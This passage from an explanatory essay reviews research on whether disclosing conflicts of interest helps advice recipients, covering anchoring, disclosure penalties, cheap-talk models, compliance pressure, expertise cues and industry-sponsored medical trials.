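A typical disclosure gives a recipient enough information to justify only the $18.21 estimate. Cain quotes legal wording from the brokerage Charles Schwab, which said that the firm, its employees, its consultants or their clients might hold positions in the securities it discussed. A reader can't tell from this which way the advice might be biased. "I earn more if your estimate is high" gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To get to $15.71, a recipient has to know how much advisers with this incentive usually inflate their advice, and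 how much they inflate it after disclosing the incentive. A large investor who has followed hundreds of recommendations may have learned this, but a patient, a small investor or a physician reading a trial's funding statement probably has not.

Knowing the size of the bias also helps more than knowing only that it exists. In the example, the recipient's uncertainty before any advice has a standard deviation of $5. Advice with a bias he can only guess at reduces this to about $4. If he knew the bias was exactly $7, the same advice would reduce it to about $2.60, as would advice from someone with no conflict.

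### Why recipients discount too little

The house-price figures show roughly how far people fall short. Recipients' average discount was 36% of the average exaggeration without disclosure and 50% with it. Cain also plotted estimates against suggestions and found that estimates followed suggestions less closely with disclosure, which corresponds to a smaller *w*. But the exaggeration was much larger with disclosure, and on average half of it remained in recipients' estimates.

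One likely reason is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Cain describes a demonstration by Russo and Shoemaker, who asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treat the sum as a year. People then said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and guessed the actual year, which was 451. Their guesses leaned strongly towards the year they had calculated.

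An anchor still affects people's judgments when they know that someone chose it to influence the outcome. Cain cites a mock-jury study by Hastie, Schkade and Payne in which the plaintiff's side asked for damages of either $15–50 million or $50–150 million. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. Expertise gives little protection against anchors either. When Northcraft and Neale changed the listing price of a house, professional estate agents' appraisals moved with it.

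In the formula, the recipient starts from his own guess and moves towards the advice. Someone who anchors starts from the advice and moves away from it, usually not far enough. It is harder to prove that he has made a mistake when the anchor is advice than when it is a phone number, which people should ignore because it has no bearing on Attila. A conflicted adviser has usually seen something that the recipient has not, so he should stay somewhat close to her figure.

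Cain and Don Moore tested whether a warning about the source of a number weakens its pull. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. More accurate answers gave students a better chance of winning one of three $100 prizes. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50% too high (422 million) or 50% too low (141 million) and said whether the truth was above or below it. Each student also read one of four warnings:

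- the figures came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high
- the figures came from someone who wanted their answers to be too low
- the figures were random
- the figures came from someone who may have wanted to push their answers one way or another, which imitated the vague disclosures common in industry

Answers averaged about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean after a high figure and about 0.35 below it after a low one. The warnings had no significant effect, even on students who had read that someone was trying to push their answers up.

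The study is unpublished (Cain's dissertation lists it as an "unwritten experiment"), and with only about 28 students per warning, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also paired every warning with both high and low figures, so some students saw a population of 422 million and read that its source wanted a low answer. This may have made the warning hard to believe. The study is reasonable evidence that a warning doesn't remove anchoring, but the house-price result suggests that disclosure can at least weaken it.

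People also hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. A buyer who hears from an agent that a house is worth $280,000 may decide that its new kitchen and quiet street explain the price. If he then learns that the agent earns more from a higher price, he still has the kitchen and the street as reasons to believe the figure. Trying not to think about the advice may not help, because attempts to suppress a thought sometimes make it come back more often, as Cain notes.

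All of this can happen to a recipient who knows that he should discount. Other recipients don't discount because they think their own adviser is too honest to be biased. In the example, such a recipient would settle on $21.62, as if his adviser had disclosed nothing. Cain cites research by Gibbons and colleagues, who found that many patients accept that gifts and payments might affect doctors in general, but few can imagine them affecting their own doctor. If gifts and payments do affect doctors in general, some of these patients must be wrong about their own.

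People may also have too little to compare the advice with. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, recipients with a single conflicted adviser took her advice more or less at face value, with or without disclosure. This result is more discouraging than the one for house prices. When recipients also heard from an adviser with no conflict, they put less weight on the conflicted advice. But they discounted it properly only when they knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and they received both pieces of advice at the same time.

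The formula shows why a second opinion should help. Suppose an adviser with no conflict says that the jar holds $17, with the same $3 noise. The recipient combines this with his own guess and the conflicted adviser's $24. His estimate is then $17.44 if he thinks the bias could go either way and $16.54 if he expects it to be $7 upward. These estimates are 90 cents apart, compared with $2.50 without the second opinion, so misjudging the bias matters much less.

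### When the advice is good

Discounting a conflicted adviser's recommendation can also hurt the recipient, because some advisers resist the temptation to give biased advice and others happen to gain from the option that is best for the recipient. Sah and Feiler's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (2020) reported six experiments, with 1,766 participants in total, on what disclosure does in such cases. It found a disclosure penalty, meaning that advisers lost trust for disclosing a conflict even when their advice was good.

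In the first experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries, called Portfolio A and Portfolio B. Each paid a prize that depended on the roll of a die. A was worth $17 on average and B $13, and in a pilot survey 93% of people preferred A. Everyone read a recommendation to choose A. Half also read that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they chose A, so A was the better choice for her as well as for them.

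With disclosure, 33% of participants wanted a different adviser for a future decision, compared with 14% without it. Ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness fell from 4.96 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale. Some participants could see everything she could, while others could not see what happened on a roll of six. Disclosure reduced trust even among those with full information, which suggests that people didn't distrust her only because they couldn't check her advice.

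Wanting a new adviser isn't clearly a mistake, though. Recommending the better portfolio is weaker evidence of an adviser's honesty when she earns $10 for it than when she gains nothing, because a selfish adviser would also recommend it for the $10. It could be sensible for the client to trust her less next time, when their interests might conflict. Choosing the worse portfolio is harder to defend, but among participants with full information, 13% did so after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one. Sah and Feiler suggest that these participants may have wanted to punish the adviser for having a conflict.

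A second experiment measured in dollars how much students distrusted their adviser. After the same portfolio task, 164 students learned that their adviser had already decided how to split $10 with them. They could accept her split, without knowing what it was, or take a guaranteed sum. Students whose adviser had disclosed a conflict preferred the guaranteed sum until it fell to $3.13 on average, compared with $3.69 for the others, so they were willing to give up 56 cents more to avoid depending on her. In a third experiment, the adviser appeared to disclose voluntarily, writing "I would like you to know" instead of "I am required to tell you", but 50% of participants still wanted to replace her, compared with 27% without disclosure.

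Sah and Feiler explain the penalty by the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character and overlook circumstances. When people learn that an adviser earns a bonus, they ask what sort of person would accept it, even if her employer imposed the arrangement on everyone.

Disclosure can also make an adviser look better if she recommends something that costs her money. Sah and Feiler call this the altruistic signal. In their fourth experiment, advisers earned a bonus for recommending Portfolio B. When they recommended B, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted a replacement from 32% to 56%. When they recommended A and gave up the bonus, the share was 19% without disclosure and 20% with it. Sah and Feiler think that the penalty and the altruistic signal cancelled each other out. That is possible, but the share would also have stayed about the same if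 neither effect was present.

The fifth experiment provides some support for their reading. Advisers again recommended A against their own interest, and some clients also learned that the adviser had no control over the bonus. Of these clients, 7% wanted to replace their adviser, compared with 18% after an ordinary disclosure and 14% after none. The 7% was statistically significantly lower than the 18%, but not the 14%. These clients also rated their adviser as significantly more trustworthy than either other group did.

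In the last experiment, 212 people imagined that a doctor had advised against a CT scan for their daughter after a minor car accident. They trusted him more if he added that, as at most hospitals, he would have earned a fee for the scan. Everyone who learned about the fee also heard that it was standard practice, so the experiment can't show how much that detail affected their trust.

Only the medical experiment was preregistered, and participants knew almost nothing about their adviser except her recommendation and her bonus. A client who has known an adviser for ten years might excuse the bonus, or feel more betrayed by it. Still, the penalty appeared among both students and working adults, and in all three experiments where the adviser's interest matched the client's. If most advisers in a field give good advice, disclosure could harm recipients more through needless distrust than it helps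 them through justified distrust.

### Recipients who make no mistakes

Economists have also studied whether disclosure would help recipients who reason perfectly. Most of this work builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models advice as cheap talk, meaning that the adviser's messages have no direct effect on her payoff and the recipient cannot check them.

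Suppose a jar is equally likely to hold any amount between $10 and $30, and the adviser knows the amount. The recipient wants to estimate it correctly, but the adviser wants his estimate to be $2 too high. Each loses the square of the difference between his estimate and the one they wanted, and both know these aims and losses. If she always added $2, he would subtract $2. She would then want to add $4, he would subtract $4, and so on, so he can't rely on any exact figure she gives.

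He can rely on a vaguer statement. Suppose she says "low" when the jar holds less than $16 and "high" when it holds more. He guesses $13, the middle of the low range, when he hears "low", and $23 when he hears "high". She has no reason to lie. If the jar holds exactly $16, she wants him to guess $18, which is equally far from $13 and $23. The guess she wants is closer to $13 if the jar holds less than $16, and closer to $23 if the jar holds more.

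Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, the adviser divides the possible amounts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true amount is in. The closer their interests, the more ranges she can use. In this example, a bias of $1 allows three ranges and a bias of $2 only two. With a bias of $5 or more, she can tell him nothing useful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

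The recipient in this model knows the direction and exact size of the adviser's bias and draws every inference correctly. The adviser cares only about her own payoff. The result that the recipient is better off when their interests are closer also assumes that they settle on the most informative equilibrium, since there is always another in which she gives uninformative advice and he ignores it. The coin-jar and house-price recipients knew far less about their advisers, and real advisers are often somewhat reluctant to mislead.

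In *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) found that in many cases both the expert and the recipient do better without disclosure.

The jar example can show how, if the bias stays at $2 but half of advisers want the estimate too high and half want it too low. Without disclosure, the recipient doesn't know which kind of adviser he has. An adviser who wants a high estimate says "high" when the jar holds more than $18, while one who wants a low estimate says it only above $22. The recipient allows for both possibilities and guesses $24.80 on hearing "high" and $15.20 on hearing "low". The inputs are invented. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

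| What he knows | She says "high" above | His guess after "low" | His guess after "high" | His typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a high estimate | $16 | $13.00 | $23.00 | $3.51 |
| She wants a low estimate | $24 | $17.00 | $27.00 | $3.51 |
| She could want either | $18 or $22 | $15.20 | $24.80 | $3.21 |

Disclosure makes him less accurate because it makes her words less informative. When he knows that she wants a high estimate, "high" has to cover everything from $16 to $30, so he learns little from it. When he doesn't know, "low" and "high" divide the jars more evenly. She also does better without disclosure, because his guesses are closer on average to the ones she wants. If her bias were $5, he could learn nothing useful from her words with disclosure, but could still learn something without it.

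*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) lists the assumptions the result needs when biases are opposite. The recipient does not know the direction of the bias, the bias is not too large, and the adviser knows the truth perfectly but can communicate only through cheap talk. The possible true values are also equally likely, and losses grow with the square of the distance, as with the jar. Li's earlier working paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that disclosure never benefits either side when the direction of the bias is unknown. The 2008 paper also covers advisers who all lean the same way but by different amounts. In that case, secrecy lets the more biased adviser communicate more precisely, because the recipient can't single her out for suspicion.

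Li and Liu change two of the assumptions. Their adviser may not know the answer, and can stay silent but cannot lie, as when professional rules punish false statements. In their example, a homeowner is deciding whether to lease or buy solar panels, and the salesperson's commission might favour either. If the homeowner knows which option he favours and he says nothing, she suspects that he is hiding bad news and moves her decision away from that option. That protects her if he is hiding something, but if he doesn't know the answer, she has moved for no reason. In this preliminary draft, disclosure hurts the recipient when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to know the answer, but helps if the adviser always knows it.

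These models fit the solar panel salesperson better than they fit an adviser who earns a commission on one fund, because the adviser's clients can guess which fund she would like to sell. They also leave out the main reason for requiring disclosure, which is that many real recipients take advice at face value until someone tells them about the conflict. Recipients in the models already know that the adviser is biased and allow for it.

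## How disclosure can increase compliance and trust

Disclosure can shrink *d* in two ways. A recipient who sees that an adviser is biased and distrusts her advice may still follow it, to avoid suggesting to her face that she is biased or costing her a bonus she has just told him about. Disclosure can also make him trust her more, if the disclosed tie makes her sound like an expert.

### The die-roll experiments

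*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people received bad advice. In five of them, recipients had all the information their adviser had, so they could see that the advice was bad.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger. This recipient had to choose between two die rolls, A and B, each with six possible prizes. The prizes were similar, except that A included a $20 Amazon voucher where B had a chocolate bar. In a pilot survey, 98% of people preferred A.

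Some advisers got a roll of their own whatever the recipient chose. The others had a conflict of interest, because they got a roll only if he chose B. The adviser wrote her recommendation on a form that listed all the prizes, handed it to the recipient and watched him circle his choice. With disclosure, she also had to write that she would get a roll if he chose B and nothing if he chose A.

Almost all the advisers without a conflict recommended A. Most of those with a conflict recommended B, and disclosure made no significant difference to how many did. But recipients were much more likely to follow a recommendation of B when the conflict was disclosed. With disclosure, 81% chose B, compared with 53% without it. Among all recipients with a conflicted adviser, including the few who got good advice, 76% chose B with disclosure and 42% without it.

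Recipients followed the advice for reasons other than believing it. When the adviser disclosed her conflict of interest, they agreed less that she had put their interests first (2.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.35 without disclosure) and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more discomfort about turning her down (3.14 against 2.57) and more pressure to help her. They didn't rate her as more honest, so they probably weren't rewarding her for being open.

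The researchers call this pressure to help the adviser the "panhandler effect". Once both people know that the adviser gains if the recipient says yes, "I earn a bonus if you choose B" starts to sound like "please choose B". The recipient gives in reluctantly, as in Cain's example of the beggar. Advisers who disclosed thought their recipients felt more obliged to help them, so an unscrupulous adviser could learn to use disclosure as a sales technique.

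Later experiments varied the set-up. The table shows how many recipients chose B when their adviser recommended it. The last three rows come from one experiment.

| Set-up | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | 81% |
| More valuable prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Only the adviser knew what one prize was | 64% | 87% |
| Recipient chose in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
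| Same recipients reconsidered in private | 28% | 50% |
| Recipient chose in private from the start | 15% | 59% |

Each comparison had only about 50 to 75 recipients, so the percentages are rough, but disclosure increased compliance in every one. Raising the top prize to a $50 voucher made recipients less willing to follow bad advice when the conflict of interest was not disclosed, but not when it was disclosed. The stakes were still far smaller than those of an operation or a pension.

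### Third-party disclosure and private decisions

If the pressure comes from the exchange between two people, it should weaken when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. In the third experiment, every recipient learned about the conflict, either from the adviser or from a private note in the experimenters' instructions. When advisers recommended B, 84% of recipients chose it after a personal disclosure and 52% after reading the note. Both groups trusted the advice about equally, but those who read the note felt less pressure to follow it.

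A fourth experiment tested whether compliance depends on the adviser knowing that the recipient has been warned. When the adviser disclosed the conflict herself, 92% of recipients followed the bad advice. When a note disclosed it instead, 72% followed the advice if the note said the adviser knew about the warning, and 47% did if it said she didn't. In this last case, the adviser can't infer from a refusal whether the recipient wants to help her, because she doesn't know that he has heard of her bonus.

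This is good evidence that third-party disclosure is better than personal disclosure, but not that it is better than no disclosure, because neither of these experiments included a group that received none. After reading the note, 52% of recipients took the bad advice, almost the same as the 53% who took it without any disclosure in the paper's first experiment, even though the researchers had since made B slightly less attractive. Third-party disclosure may therefore have removed the extra pressure without giving recipients any protection. The note also told recipients not to mention the conflict to the adviser, which Sah and colleagues acknowledge could have hinted that they should ignore her.

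The fifth experiment tested the effect of privacy. Some recipients chose in front of the adviser and could change their minds after she left. With disclosure, 88% chose B at first, but 43% of those switched to A once they were alone, leaving 50% with B. Without disclosure, nobody who had chosen B switched. Recipients who believed the bad advice had no reason to reconsider, while many who had felt pressured into following it switched when they could do so privately.

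Disclosure still increased compliance when recipients made their only choice in private, after the adviser had left. With disclosure, 59% followed bad advice, compared with 15% without it. The adviser would learn what they had chosen only days later, when she either received a $5 voucher or did not. Recipients may have complied because they felt guilty about the voucher or still cared what she would think of them.

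### Insinuation anxiety

The panhandler effect seems less likely in a doctor's office. A patient who hears that his doctor gets a fee for enrolling him in a drug trial probably doesn't feel that he ought to raise her income. But he may worry about what she will think if he says no. Without disclosure, she could attribute his refusal to caution or satisfaction with his current drug. Once she has told him about the fee, refusing can make it look as though he thinks she is corrupt.

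In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) give that name to this reluctance to reject advice because rejection would suggest that the adviser is biased. It depends on people expecting the adviser to be impartial. A used-car dealer would not be insulted by a customer's suspicion that he wants to make a sale, but a friend who sells cars could be hurt if someone turned down a "bargain" he offered.

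In three experiments, participants imagined that they were patients and listened to a recording of a doctor's recommendation. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated how much they worried that refusing his advice would make him think they considered him biased, and how likely they were to follow the advice. The table gives the average ratings, first without and then with a disclosure by the doctor.

| What the doctor stood to gain | Insinuation anxiety | Likelihood of following the advice |
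|---|---|---|
| A fee for referring the patient to a drug trial | 2.41, then 3.13 | 3.48, then 3.30 (not significant) |
| Payment for a colonoscopy or for surgery at a centre he part-owned | 2.28, then 2.73 | 3.73, then 3.14 |
| A boost to his career from completing a drug trial | 1.98, then 2.37 | 3.01, then 2.51 |

Disclosure reduced trust and increased insinuation anxiety in all three experiments. In the second, it also made people less willing to help the doctor, so the anxiety can't have been the same thing as the panhandler effect. Telling participants that the law required the disclosure made little difference. In the third, a doctor who said his career would benefit "tremendously" caused no more anxiety than one who played down the benefit.

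However, none of these disclosures increased compliance, and two reduced it, which is the intended effect of disclosure. A disclosure from the clinic's director reduced compliance further than one from the doctor, to 2.89 in the second experiment. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine an awkward conversation underestimate how awkward it would be.

They tested this on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A middle-aged man in business casual offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards, the 253 passengers who took part could take the $5 in cash or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10 and averaged $4.72. The man was working for the researchers, but he really did earn 50 cents each time someone chose the lottery.

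When he made no recommendation, 8% of passengers chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it after mentioning that he would get a small bonus, 42% did, although they trusted him less. In a fourth group, he said that the lottery carried some risk instead of mentioning a bonus, and 17% chose it. The researchers included this group to test whether the extra conversation alone was persuading people. This check is imperfect because a warning about risk could itself put people off, but the gap between 20% and 42% does not depend on it.

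The ferry experiment gives clearer evidence that disclosure increased compliance than of why it did. Insinuation anxiety rose only slightly, and neither that rise (*p* = .07) nor any rise in the panhandler effect was statistically significant. Compliance rose only among women, from 15% to 47%, while among men it went from 32% to 29%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the groups were small, so it needs another test. Choosing the lottery also cost passengers only 28 cents on average, so many may have followed the advice because the choice hardly mattered.

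The effect of insinuation anxiety on patients' decisions is uncertain. The studies in which disclosure increased compliance involved small prizes and strangers, while the medical studies used hypothetical scenarios. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), a field experiment with real patients, found that disclosure changed neither trust nor the number of missed appointments.

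### The expertise cue

Disclosure can also make a recipient believe the advice. If a financial adviser says that she has invested in the fund she recommends, her client may take the disclosure as an expertise cue, a sign that she knows the fund well.

In the jar example from the previous section, a recipient who thought his adviser was unbiased took $2.38 off her suggestion of $24 because he allowed for random noise of about $3. If her disclosure convinces him that she is a real expert whose noise is only $1, he takes off 35 cents. These inputs are also invented.

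Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied men newly diagnosed with localised prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation are similarly effective treatments, but specialists tend to prefer the one they provide. In one survey, 79% of surgeons said they would choose surgery for themselves, and 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation. Some surgeons warn their patients about this by saying something like "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery".

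The researchers analysed transcripts of 219 consultations at four hospitals for US military veterans. Of the 35 men to whom surgeons admitted a bias, 25 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 (26%) of the 184 men who heard no such admission (University of Utah Health, *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them*, 2016).

This difference is too large to be luck, but the admission may not have caused all of it. Surgeons chose whether to mention their bias, and those who did also recommended surgery more forcefully. Disclosing may have led them to push harder, as it did advisers in the studies with jars and houses, or they may have disclosed because they were already pushing. The two groups of patients had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand, and the result held after adjustment for cancer stage and other factors. But one group had only 35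 men, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference between the groups.

To isolate the effect of disclosure, the researchers randomly assigned 447 men without prostate cancer to watch a video of an actor playing a surgeon, either with or without a disclosure of bias. Of the men who saw the disclosure, 74% chose surgery, compared with about 65% of those who did not see it. The experiment supports a causal effect, but of roughly 9 percentage points rather than the 45 in the hospitals.

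The script also makes the result harder to interpret. According to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), the actor admitted his bias and then added, "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation." Men who heard this didn't need to infer his expertise in surgery, because he had stated it. The line came from a transcript of a real surgeon, but the experiment can't show whether admitting a bias is persuasive without the claim of expertise.

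Experiments with a sponsored blog avoid this problem. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) used a real post by a popular blogger about making a small flat look bigger, which praised Apartment Guide, a website for people looking to rent. The readers were aged 18 to 24, and some of them also saw a statement in large bold type that the website had sponsored the post and paid her to review it.

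These readers trusted the blogger more, particularly her expertise, and were more inclined to take her advice, share the post and click through to the sponsor. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards, so it seems to have influenced many readers who hardly thought about it. Readers may have assumed that companies pay only bloggers who know their subject. Disclosures were also rare, appearing in only 346 of the more than 150,000 posts the researchers examined from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs.

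In another experiment, some readers were asked to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. This made the post less persuasive, and only these readers saw the blogger as more biased than readers who were shown no disclosure did. But it often only brought the post's persuasiveness back down to about what it was without a disclosure.

### Which effect to expect in which setting

People feel social pressure to comply when refusing would disappoint someone, so the pressure should be strongest when the adviser discloses in person and waits for an answer, and weakest in print. Disclosure can also make the adviser seem more expert, and this works in both settings, since the effect appeared in a blog and in videos of a consultation.

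How much attention recipients pay to the disclosure probably matters more for the expertise cue. The die-roll recipients had little to read except two lists of prizes and a statement about the adviser's incentive, and their trust fell. The men watching the surgeon had two cancer treatments to compare, and the blog readers had a post about decorating to read. The writing prompt is the best evidence for this explanation, because it changed how much readers thought about the disclosure without changing the disclosure. Printing a disclosure in large bold type evidently doesn't guarantee that people will think about it.

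The studies also measured different kinds of trust. The die-roll researchers asked whether the adviser had put the recipient's interests first, while the blog and surgeon studies found their effects mainly in ratings of expertise. A recipient can come to doubt an adviser's motives while respecting her knowledge more. That seems to have happened with the surgeon videos. Men who heard the disclosure were more likely to think the surgeon was biased (66%, compared with 40% of the others), but they were also more likely to choose surgery.

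A recipient under pressure needs a way to refuse without facing the adviser. That would not help the blog reader, who is already alone and needs a reason to stop and think about who paid for the post.

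## Disclosure in medicine and scientific publishing

Like the blog reader, a doctor who reads about a drug trial is under no social pressure to accept its findings. But to discount them properly, she needs to know how much a company's money changes the reported results of its trials.

### Sponsored studies and favourable results

The main estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

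Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rate that evidence as low-quality. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to support a conclusion.

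The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checks the methods will therefore miss whatever makes sponsored results more favourable. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could run a trial well but still mislead readers by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

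A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 89% of 409 industry-sponsored trials. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the funding with others. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials that made their full protocol available and 84% of those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 89% is probably higher than the figure for sponsored trials in general, because researchers may cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones.

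### Association and cause

Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" that company funding biases results. It is strong evidence of an association, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may drop weaker drugs early and pay for trials of those more likely to work.

What a reader should do about the association between sponsorship and favourable results depends on its cause. The table below uses invented inputs, with both kinds of sponsored trial producing favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent trials.

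| Trials | Tested drugs that work | Favourable result if the drug works | Favourable result if it doesn't | All favourable results | Chance that a drug with a favourable result works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Sponsor biases the trial | 50% | 90% | 37% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Sponsor picks better drugs | 72.5% | 80% | 20% | 63.5% | 91% |

A reader who learns that a company paid for a trial should trust a favourable result less if sponsors bias their trials, but more if sponsors only pick better drugs to test.

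Bias probably explains at least part of the gap. Lundh and colleagues found less agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies than in others, although this finding rests on only six papers. Testing better drugs would improve both results and conclusions, so it wouldn't explain the lower agreement. Internal company documents made public through lawsuits are more direct evidence. According to *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, they have revealed how favourable results from industry trials were selectively reported and the interpretation of others was changed. But a reader can't tell from the documents how much of the 1.27 is due to bias, and so still can't work out the correct discount.

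### Peer reviewers at a medical journal

Peer reviewers should be unusually good at using disclosures, because they are experts, their job is to find faults, and authors usually don't learn who they are. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether declarations change reviewers' judgments. George Loewenstein also helped run the coin-jar experiment.

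The trial took place at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where reviewers do not normally see authors' declarations. Between June 2014 and January 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. Software chose at random whether a manuscript's first reviewer would receive the declarations by email, then alternated for the rest. For 888 manuscripts, the researchers could compare ratings from at least one reviewer who had received the declarations and at least one who had not.

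Reviewers rated how desirable each manuscript was for publication, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Manuscripts | Number | Rating without declarations | Rating with declarations | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors declared a conflict | 319 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors declared commercial funding | 115 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

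The study was large enough to find an effect that mattered. In earlier research, the journal's editors had typically said it would take a difference of 0.4 points to change their decision on a manuscript. The data are hard to reconcile with a drop of even 0.1 points when authors declared a conflict.

The reviewers didn't necessarily make a mistake. The journal's form, which thousands of medical journals use, asks about grants of any kind, so a "conflict" could be a government or university grant. More of the manuscripts with declared conflicts had government funding (27%) than commercial funding (22%), and reviewers had little reason to mark down a paper because the government had paid for it. The 115 manuscripts with commercial funding are a better test, and the data for those rule out a drop of 0.4 but not one of 0.2.

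Of the reviewers who had received the declarations, 78% remembered them. In a follow-up survey, reviewers said conflicts of interest were important and strongly believed in their own ability to correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what rating they would have given in the other group, the average was 2.67, almost the same as the average of 2.69 they had actually given. Of the 221 reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the declarations had not affected their comments at all.

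The reviewers' answers to another question may explain this. They rated their agreement that the authors had significant conflicts of interest from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average was 1.35 when the authors had declared no conflict and 2.11 when they had declared one. So reviewers noticed the declarations, but on average they still disagreed that the conflicts were significant. In the terms used for the jars and houses, they may have kept *d* the same because they didn't think *b* was large.

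The reviewers also had no instructions on how to use the disclosures. John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer who learns of a serious conflict should recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or consult another expert. They suggest that editors could bring in a methodologist or an extra reviewer for such papers. They tested only one journal and did not analyse the text of the reviews, so disclosure could have made some comments sharper without changing the ratings.

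### Physicians reading about new drugs

Physicians discounted much more in the experiment reported in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote abstracts of fictional trials of them. They varied the quality of each trial and its funding. Each abstract either named no funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a large drug company and added that the lead author had financial ties to it. Each of the 269 internists (doctors who specialise in treating adults) read three abstracts.

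Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes results on how funding disclosures affected doctors' judgments of drug trials. Compared with no funding statement, disclosing company funding reduced the odds that a doctor would see the trial as highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of confidence in its results by 29%, and the odds of willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. If, hypothetically, half of the doctors would have prescribed the drug with no statement, a 32% reduction in the odds would leave about 40%. Compared with NIH funding, company funding made doctors about half as willing to prescribe.

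Doctors discounted company-funded trials whether the design was strong or weak. Kesselheim and colleagues think a trial's methods should mostly determine its credibility, and they worry that excessive scepticism could keep good treatments from patients. But the Cochrane review found that standard checks on methods don't explain why sponsored studies are more favourable, so it can be reasonable to discount even a trial that looks rigorous. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes a similar argument. Readers can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting. If these are more common with industry funding, readers should discount sponsored trials, though nobody knows by how much.

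The experiment may exaggerate how much doctors discount in practice. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012), which defends the doctors' scepticism, participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. Each participant also read three abstracts with different funding, so the funding was hard to miss. John and colleagues add that doctors know distrusting industry is the "correct" answer.

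Other experiments found little or no discounting. Disclosure had no large effect on French general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable and relevant with or without a disclosure of industry funding, although they were critical of the industry. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, describe a similar gap among American obstetricians and gynaecologists, who said in a survey that clinicians should discount claims from researchers with conflicts but did not do so in a randomised simulation.

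Together, these experiments suggest that many physicians accept that they should discount sponsored research but reliably do so only when something draws their attention to the sponsor. This fits the blog experiments, in which readers needed a prompt before the disclosure made them more suspicious.

### Patients at the Cleveland Clinic

Rose and colleagues tested disclosure on 1,903 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in 2015 and 2016. All had appointments with physicians who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly chose which patients would get appointment letters that disclosed these payments. Some of these letters also explained the possible risks of such ties, the possible benefits, or both.

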